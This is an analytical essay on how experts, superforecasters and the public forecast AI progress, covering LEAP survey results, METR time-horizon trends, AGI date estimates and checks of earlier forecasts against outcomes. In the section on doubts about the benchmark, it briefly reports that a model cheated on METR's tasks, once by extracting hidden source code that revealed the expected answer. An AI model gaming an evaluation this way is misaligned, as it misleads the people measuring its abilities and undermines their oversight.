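LEAP's first repeated question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists give a probability for each level AI might reach by 2040, which yields an expected level for each person.

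The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers people gave in the summer of 2025 with the same people's answers in the spring of 2026:

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Over nine months of rapid AI progress, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast and 15% went up by more than that. The other 11% went down by more than a level, meaning they expected AI to matter less than they had before.

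Noise probably doesn't explain the rise in the averages, though it must account for some of the movement, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Because 26% of individual changes exceeded one level, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 if they followed a bell curve. At least 204 of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times were experts, so chance would typically shift the experts' average by only about 0.06. The superforecasters' larger rise is also about three times what chance would typically produce in a group of 60.

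The superforecasters started out more sceptical than the experts but closed about half the gap in nine months. In 2025 their most common choice for AI's likeliest level was "technology of the decade"; by 2026 it was "technology of the century". The public's view hardly changed, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

### Agreement about December, disagreement about eight hours

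The 2026 answers come from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11. In the same survey the institute asked how long METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and when an AI would first reach 8 hours. When the survey opened, the best model's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The table also shows the doubling times implied by each group's medians, assuming each predicted year means the middle of that year.

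| Group | Median horizon, end of 2026 | Implied doubling time, rest of 2026 | Median year for 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 | 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 | 7.4 years |

In the experts' forecasts, going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours (1.18 doublings) takes 8.4 months, while going from 3.4 to 8 hours (another 1.23 doublings) takes 42 months. The second figure assumes that 2030 means the middle of the year, but the contrast remains if it means the start, which gives a later doubling time of 2.4 years, or the end, which gives 3.2 years. For superforecasters, the range is 10 to 20 months.

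If each group had extended its own pace for 2026, all three would have predicted an 8-hour horizon before the end of 2027. METR's slowest published trend, the seven-month doubling time it reported in March 2025, would reach that horizon in September 2027.

The December forecasts of experts and superforecasters were very close to that trend, which would take the horizon from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 by the end of the year. But METR had since measured faster growth. Its updated trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days, would give 3.7 hours, and its trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would give 5.8. Every group's median December forecast was below both. The early Claude Mythos Preview result of 3.1 hours, which METR published three days before the survey closed, already covered most of the growth that experts and superforecasters expected for the rest of the year.

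These doubling times are calculated from group medians and may not match what any individual panelist expects. Suppose one panelist answers 2 hours and 2030, another 3.4 hours and 2028, and a third 4 hours and 2031. Their medians, 3.4 hours and 2030, match the experts' and imply a doubling time of 34 months after 2026, but their individual answers imply 21, 15 and 54 months. The institute has both answers from each panelist, so it could calculate each person's doubling time and see how many expect growth to slow so sharply.

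### Four possible explanations

Some panelists may expect a slowdown. Experts who gave low forecasts in earlier waves wrote about shortages of energy and training data, and about growth curves flattening out. But the experts' medians, taken literally, imply a drastic slowdown, with growth becoming almost five times slower around New Year's Day 2027. Even if the change were smoother, each doubling would have to take about 3.6 times as long as the one before, with the first taking 6 months and the next 22.

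Distrust of the trend is a subtler explanation, and it can have a large effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks the horizon doubles every 7.1 months but sees a 4% chance each month that growth stops for good. The chance that growth lasts through December is 71%, so their median for the end of 2026 is 3.4 hours, the same as for someone with no doubts. But reaching 8 hours takes about 17 months, and the chance that growth lasts that long is just under 50%, so this forecaster should say that AI will more likely than not never reach 8 hours. If the monthly risk were 3%, their median date for reaching 8 hours would be September 2027.

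Real forecasters presumably expect a stalled trend to restart eventually, so they would give a date in the 2030s instead of "never". The example still shows that people with nearly identical views can agree on a forecast for December but differ by many years on when the trend will reach 8 hours. This could explain much of the gap between experts and superforecasters, even if neither group has made a mistake.

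Doubt about the benchmark is also reasonable. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take 8 hours or more, and measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. In June METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A panelist who foresaw these problems might think AI could do 8-hour tasks well before METR could confirm it.

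But superforecasters, who have years of practice reading the exact terms of forecasting questions, gave the earliest date. If worries about the benchmark explained the late answers, one would expect superforecasters to worry most. It is also not obvious why such worries would lead to an answer of 2037.

The last possibility is that many panelists never connected the two questions. For the first, they could look at 1.5 hours and ask how much it might grow in eight months. For the second, they may have asked themselves when AI would do a full day's work and written down a year that felt right. The groups' order fits this explanation. Superforecasters, who had spent the longest on earlier surveys, stayed closest to simple extrapolation, and members of the public, who had spent the least time, were furthest from it. This is weak evidence, because there are only three groups and they also differ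 in many other ways. Still, it's hard to see how the public's figure could be a considered view, since a doubling time of 7.4 years is almost thirteen times the longest one METR had reported.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports Wave 4 of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of just 15 problems, so the jump looks more dramatic as a percentage than as a count. But the small number of problems doesn't explain why the median expert expected three more correct answers to take four years.

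These answers don't fit the idea that people rely more on trends as a target gets further away. The experts' forecast for December almost matched METR's slowest trend, but their forecast for 8 hours differed from it by almost three years. They may have relied instead on a more general pattern, such as technologies taking longer than enthusiasts expect. If so, they relied more on that general pattern and less on the measured trend for the more distant target. Construal-level theory could fit that result, but only if one decides after the fact which pattern counts as the abstract one.

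### Whether AI has reached eight hours

AI may already have an 80% time horizon of 8 hours, meaning that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 8 hours. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate, which matters because a model's time horizon depends on the success rate required.

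If the working week refers to 50% success, the 80% horizon could be far shorter. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, an eighth as long. At that ratio, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 5 hours. But if the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since the Mythos Preview result in May, it passed 8 hours in early October and had reached about 10.6 hours when METR published its update.

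One estimate is above 8 hours and the other is below, and METR's newer, longer tasks may have changed the ratio between the horizons. But the gap between the estimates amounts to only months of progress. Even starting from the lower estimate, the horizon would reach 8 hours around the start of February 2027 at the current pace, about a year before the year superforecasters chose and three years before the year experts chose.

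### AGI in 2050

Wave 8 also included a question about AGI. LEAP's definition requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, AI beat top-10% professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. A footnote in the institute's write-up gives a different standard, beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and the best person in the world is much harder to beat than someone in the top 10%.

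The median year of 2050 is easy to misread because it is conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then said when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date with an overall probability of 50% is therefore around 2057 or 2058. (This treats the medians as one person's beliefs, so it's only approximate.)

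The wording also adds a delay unrelated to technology, because the forecast is for when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. They may not agree until years after a system meets the definition.

A gap of twenty years between an 8-hour horizon and AGI isn't absurd. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The definition of AGI covers every occupation, including the jobs at which AI is worst. METR also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when the work is scored automatically.

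But the experts' near-term pace and their AGI date still fit together badly. If the horizon kept doubling every 7.1 months for the twenty years from mid-2030, it would exceed a hundred billion hours, so anyone who expects that pace to last and accepts the experts' AGI date must believe that the horizon is almost no guide to AGI. At the slower pace implied for the years after 2026, the horizon would reach about 1,060 hours in mid-2050, or roughly half a working year, which is a plausible threshold for very capable AI. The experts' AGI date is therefore consistent with their forecast for the 8-hour horizon, but their forecast for December looks out of place.

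The superforecasters' answers suggest that few people derive their AGI date from the time horizon. They expected AI to reach an 8-hour time horizon in two years, about half the experts' four. If they had expected faster growth and extrapolated it to AGI, their wait for AGI should also have been about half as long. But they gave the same 80% probability as the experts and a median of 2047, only three years earlier. They seem to have looked harder at the trend when the institute asked about it, and then to have answered the AGI question from much the same general considerations as everyone else.

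### Where the groups differ

Superforecasters rarely expected more AI progress than experts did. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts from the first three waves where it was clear which answer implied more progress. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts on 69% of them, expected less progress on 26% and expected more on 4%. Members of the public expected less progress than experts on 71% and more on 21%.

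Some of the differences are large. The median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, by 2030, while the median member of the public said 50%. Experts expected people to use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the public. Experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the public expected 12% and superforecasters 8%.

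Murphy and colleagues checked whether carelessness might explain the public's lower forecasts. They matched 832 members of the public to their record on an earlier set of short-term questions, then compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of forecasts and more on 22%, with no clear difference on the rest, so members of the public who are good at forecasting evidently don't share the experts' view.

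A person's profession predicts even less about their forecasts. Experts disagree a great deal, but mostly with others in their own field. When the four kinds of expert were compared, 7.8% of comparisons showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists did not stand out as sceptics, nor industry staff as enthusiasts.

Which group gives the higher forecast can depend on how far away the date is. The institute asked what share of sales of recently approved drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2027, the public's median was 2.5% and the experts' was 1.6%. For 2040, the public said 15% and the experts 25%. Experts apparently knew that approval takes many years and that few AI-discovered drugs were far along, so they started lower and then assumed growth would compound. Superforecasters gave much the same answers as experts for 2027 and 2030 but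 said 45% for 2040. As with the time horizon, groups that agree about the next year or two can disagree widely about later years.

The gap between superforecasters and experts doesn't always widen with distance, though. On driverless cars, the two groups differed slightly more about 2027 than about 2030. Disagreement among individual experts doesn't consistently grow with distance either. Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in experts' forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. For AI-assisted work hours, disagreement accounted for 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030. For AI-discovered drugs, it fell from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, the split for experts was almost even. Among the public, personal uncertainty made up only 37%, so members of the public disagreed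 with each other more than their stated uncertainty would suggest.

One apparent exception to the public's caution is unreliable. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and the public 26%. But the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely but expects panelists to sometimes misjudge it should answer with a different number. The institute later corrected its wording, but some panelists had probably misread the question in the same way, so it is unclear exactly what the answers mean.

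The public doesn't always give the latest dates. In Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The public's median was 2031, the experts' 2032 and the superforecasters' 2033. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in Wave 9, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The public seems to doubt that AI will have big effects, good or bad, more than it doubts that AI will make a few people very rich.

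There are few independent checks on the public's answers. Murphy and colleagues point out that the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they expect AI to affect them over the next twenty years, but has not asked them for predictions that anyone could later mark right or wrong.

### The reasons people give

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and they produced 1.7 million words in the first three waves, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues compared the explanations of experts who gave high and low forecasts on each question. They didn't compare the three groups' reasons, so it is unclear whether the public relies more than experts do on the AI system most recently in the news. About 47% of superforecasters' explanations exceeded 100 words, compared with 25% of experts'.

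People who expect fast progress cite both trends and particular systems. On the general speed of AI progress, one said METR's results implied that AI would do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. On FrontierMath, several extrapolated recent gains, while others argued that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini could already do better with more computing power. One wrote that scores had been jumping about 5 points every couple of months. This slightly overstated the trend, since the best score had risen from about 1% to 29% in fourteen months, or 4 points every two months.

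Sceptics use trends too. Many said that growth follows an S-curve and that its steep part was over or soon would be. On driverless cars, both sides extrapolated from history. Optimists used the technology's record, pointing out that Waymo was more than doubling every year, while sceptics used the record of claims about it, recalling years of broken promises. Murphy and colleagues' contrast between high and low forecasts is therefore not the same as the contrast between trends and capability evidence.

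The closest it comes to doing so is on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which only one had been solved at the time. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. (AI solved one in 2026.) Those with high forecasts often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one. They also mentioned AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those with low forecasts were more likely to reason from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. One mathematician among them instead looked closely at what AI could do, and concluded that it could apply known techniques but lacked the deep creativity required.

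In Wave 9, forecasters split in a similar way over when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median was 2030 for both experts and superforecasters. Those who gave early dates cited Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who gave late dates argued that governments usually regulate how a product is used, not whether it is released.

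The panelists' explanations are only weak evidence that people reason more abstractly about more distant targets. On FrontierMath, where the latest date was the end of 2030, panelists discussed particular models and score increases. On the Technological Richter Scale, where the date was 2040, one wrote that "People fundamentally don't think in exponentials", and a sceptic compared AI to bacteria, whose growth always levels off. Construal-level theory would predict this difference, but the subject of the questions could also explain it, since being asked about AI's place in human history encourages grand comparisons more than being asked about a benchmark does, whatever the date.

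A cleaner comparison would need separate explanations for near and distant dates on the same question, but panelists write a single explanation for all the dates. On the Millennium Prize Problems, though, some of the sceptics' reasons applied only to the nearer dates. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, and many sceptics thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible however good AI became. People are said to overlook practical details like this when they think about the distant future, but ignoring the rule for 2040 would be correct, because that date leaves plenty of time for a two-year wait.

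## How accurate past forecasts of AI progress were

Forecasters have made dated, numerical predictions about AI progress since at least 2021, and enough of those dates have passed to check their accuracy. In most of these exercises people expected too little progress, and superforecasters expected less than AI experts did. In one LEAP survey, for example, AI matched the median expert's 2030 forecast on a benchmark soon after the survey closed, though that one miss might be bad luck. The main exception is a survey about 2025, whose respondents mostly expected human-level AI within a few years. Their benchmark forecasts were good, but they predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue.

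### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The website AI Digest ran this survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people responded, after hearing about it through Twitter, a mailing list and the organisers' own networks. According to Epoch AI, which reviewed the results, half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. (The survey's wording covered only cognitive tasks, so these dates aren't comparable with AI Impacts' 2047.)

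| Question | What it measures | Level shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = a strong reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
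| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue | Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right only because it pooled two groups whose errors happened to offset each other. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it.

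This is unusually direct evidence of how a new result affects forecasts, because both groups answered the same question within weeks of each other. The later group overreacted slightly, but its forecast was much better than the earlier group's. Some of the overreaction may have come from the data, since the 24% was OpenAI's own measurement and Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, later measured o3 at 18.7%.

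Out-of-date starting figures made other forecasts less accurate too. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The revenue figure was also old, since OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. But forecasters could have done better even with the numbers they had. The survey listed OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's as $100 million in September 2023, with about $1 billion projected for the end of 2024. If each company had kept growing at those rates, the total at the end of 2025 would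 have been about $25 billion. Many respondents instead predicted that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

Forecasts of AI's dangers were less accurate. Respondents gave median probabilities of 60% that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The medians' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, and OpenAI changed its rating system during the year. Because of that change, Binksmith and colleagues thought in May that the third question had become impossible to settle.

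Respondents were more realistic about their own uncertainty. They could give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. About 81% of the ranges did contain it across the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue. The 81% is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks because everyone forecast the same five results, so one surprise would have made most of the ranges miss at once. Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* describes readers who did worse, with 90% ranges for AI questions so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

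### Trend extrapolation and the feel of a task

A few dozen respondents explained their benchmark forecasts. Some extrapolated from past scores, while others considered how hard the tasks seemed. Extrapolation did somewhat better, although Epoch AI summarised the explanations without scoring each type of reasoning separately.

Cybench is the clearest case of forecasters being misled by their intuition about a task. The best score reached 82%, but respondents who explained their forecasts often reasoned that the benchmark would be hard instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks.

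On RE-Bench, people who forecast a score between 0.9 and 1.2 were the most likely to rely on past rates of improvement, and the result fell in that range. Those who forecast higher scores tended to argue that AI companies would optimise heavily for such tasks, or that the tasks suited the new reasoning models. Some forecasts exceeded 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems. Forecasters who extrapolated from past progress also disagreed with each other, because they started from different data. The result is a little uncertain, since it comes from one model tested on five of the seven problems.

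Intuition about a task can also make a forecast too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath. About a quarter of its problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level mathematics might solve about three quarters of them. But those levels didn't correspond closely to how difficult the problems were for AI, and models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The reviewer also admitted giving too much weight to o3.

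The SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high, though the reasoning behind them still seems sensible. Respondents pointed out that companies worked hard to raise their scores on this benchmark, and that scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and couldn't fully explain why the best score stopped near 81%. Flawed questions probably weren't the reason, because models had between them solved 87% of the problems.

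A much smaller group made similar mistakes on the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked a version of the same questions. Twelve people gave a combined forecast of 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified, and eight people forecast revenue of $16.3 billion. The Metaculus forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, about 70% each, were more accurate than AI Digest's.

### Superforecasters and domain experts

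The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had a wider mix of people than the AI Digest survey, whose respondents had chosen to answer questions about fast AI progress. Its organisers asked 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics 172 questions, and encouraged those who disagreed to try to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a September 2025 analysis of the 38 questions with known answers.

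Four of those answers concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about AI's gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

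| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than superforecasters on AI, perhaps partly because they were optimistic about their own field. On climate technology, similar optimism made experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also predicted almost twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups predicted at least 30 times the actual amount.

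Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

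In a contest that began in August 2021, forecasters underestimated how quickly language models would improve. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, started the contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. On the MMLU benchmark, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. But progress was slower than they had predicted on a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

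Hypermind's limit on how wide a forecast could be doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the result would very likely have been above the top of his 90% range even without the limit. Timing mattered more, because the record MATH result, from a model called Minerva, came out on the same day the forecasts were for. The forecasters would have looked much better if that date had been one day earlier.

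Minerva also helps to explain why superforecasters did badly in the Persuasion Tournament. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt noted that their first forecasts for MATH, submitted around July 2022, gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, even though AI had just reached 50.3%. Many superforecasters seem to have answered before they knew about Minerva, so those who didn't follow the field could have reasoned well and still started from an outdated score. The AI experts may already have heard of Minerva.

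Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 were good. The results fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Steinhardt had written down the reasoning in advance, combining past trends with estimates of how much particular improvements would add, and later checked both. The estimates covered most of what raised the scores, though Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Metaculus did about as well. Both forecasts were made after Minerva, so the trend they could draw on already included the jump that had surprised forecasters.

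### Short-term skill and long timelines

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and the second group's small advantage could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The first group's timelines would deserve extra weight if its members were better at predicting the next year's AI, but these scores don't show that they were.

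People with short timelines did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores, but someone can expect high scores and still have long timelines. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil and Lifland disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. They could forecast the same scores for next year even if their AGI timelines differed by decades, and next year's scores wouldn't show whose timeline was right.

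Respondents to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* were about right on benchmarks, but their accuracy doesn't show that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, their median date. It would "naively" seem to, but the respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were just as accurate, so the same argument would put AI on track for their dates too.

Some people with very short timelines did well. Of the 413 people ranked, Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came 10th and 16th, and Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st. Kokotajlo ranked 8th among the 138 who answered before o3. Staff could choose whether to have their names published, so lower ranks may be missing. Kokotajlo's results show that he understands near-term AI progress well. That is a reason to take his view of 2027 seriously, but only a weak reason to accept his threshold for an Automated Coder.

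The survey also included few sceptics. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, it mostly compared people who expected HLMI in the next five years with people who expected it in the ten years after that. Its results don't show how someone who expects HLMI in 2100 would have scored.

The Persuasion Tournament, which included people with more varied views, gave a similar result on a different question. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly so that people's scores can determine how much weight their longer-term forecasts get. Such tournaments would help identify who knows the current state of AI, but on the evidence so far, they would do little to settle whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

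### LEAP's forecasts a year later

LEAP's first forecasts date from 2025, and AI has already exceeded several of them. The median expert expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. When Todd joined the panel in August 2025, he predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025. Most of them made their forecasts at least seven months before Todd joined, but their optimism about AI helped their accuracy more than the extra months of evidence helped his.

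On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted a score of 23% for 2026, and the median expert predicted 14%. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2. These two scores probably come from different sets of problems, but both are far above the forecasts.

AI companies' revenue again grew faster than people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* describes faster overall AI progress than has occurred. Even so, the largest AI company in that scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the industry by the end of the year may turn out too high.

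Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older one. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the two, but AI stayed on the faster trend. By METR's figures from that time, growth over the 21 months from March 2025 to December 2026 would be 8-fold on the older trend, which doubles every seven months, and 38-fold on the faster one, which doubles every four. A forecast halfway between them in number of doublings would be 17-fold, less than half the growth on the faster trend.

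But forecasting a value between the two trends may have been reasonable. If both trends seemed equally likely to continue, a forecast in the middle limited the error whichever one did. It also guaranteed that nearly all of the forecasts would be wrong in the same direction once one trend continued.

Todd's second mistake was not fully appreciating that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see the first step as tiny and expect more tiny steps to follow.

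The logarithmic rule must fail at high scores, since a score of 60% can't double. Extrapolating the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, avoids this problem. On FrontierMath, the rise from 2% in November 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025 multiplied the odds by about 34. At that rate, the score would have reached 89% by the end of September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have seen the odds only double in 2025 and would have predicted 55%. Extrapolating the odds helps, but the forecast still depends on whether the sudden jump from 2% to 24% counts as part of the trend.

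Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since. Five of Todd's LEAP forecasts can be judged so far, at least provisionally. Three are within the stated ranges, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### Unsolved mathematics

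The largest known forecasting error concerns mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October it had solved hundreds more open problems. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem and perhaps the most famous open question in mathematics.

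The median researcher expected a solution in about 29 years, and it came in less than two. How surprised the researchers should be depends on how much probability they gave to an early solution, which the median doesn't show. Under the simplest assumption, that the chance is the same every year, a 29-year median implies about a 5% chance of a solution within two years. LEAP's median expert was less surprised, having given a 10% chance by 2027, and Todd had given 7%.

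A forecast isn't necessarily bad because an event it gave a one-in-ten chance happens, but forecasters who expected AI to take decades to solve one famous problem can't have expected it to solve two in three months. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, and some of LEAP's sceptics had reasoned in the same way. Nobody could have used benchmark trends to test this belief about what mathematical research requires until AI started to solve open problems.

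Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026, giving AI only about a 20% chance of writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. In *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), Cotra judged that AI had passed this test "in spirit", though perhaps not literally, because it still wrote up its results poorly. AI had also earned a perfect score at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, which Cotra had thought about 80% likely. Of Cotra's ten forecasts, AI had most exceeded those about mathematics. Progress in video and event organising was roughly as forecast, and AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50% faster than expected.

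A few people did foresee the progress in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted world-class AI mathematicians within about a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was roughly right. However, many prominent people make bold predictions about AI, so some of those predictions will look right whatever happens.

### Selected questions and correlated errors

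Forecasters can only be scored on questions with clear answers, and Cotra points out that the easiest milestones to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. Benchmarks have a further bias because researchers build them to measure abilities they expect to improve soon. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Scoring the forecasters only on benchmarks would have missed these overestimates.

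Forecasts may also have been too high for work inside AI companies. Naam found that, at 80% success, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. But AI has beaten forecasts on more than artificial tests. For two years in a row, forecasters have badly underestimated revenue, which measures what customers will pay for AI.

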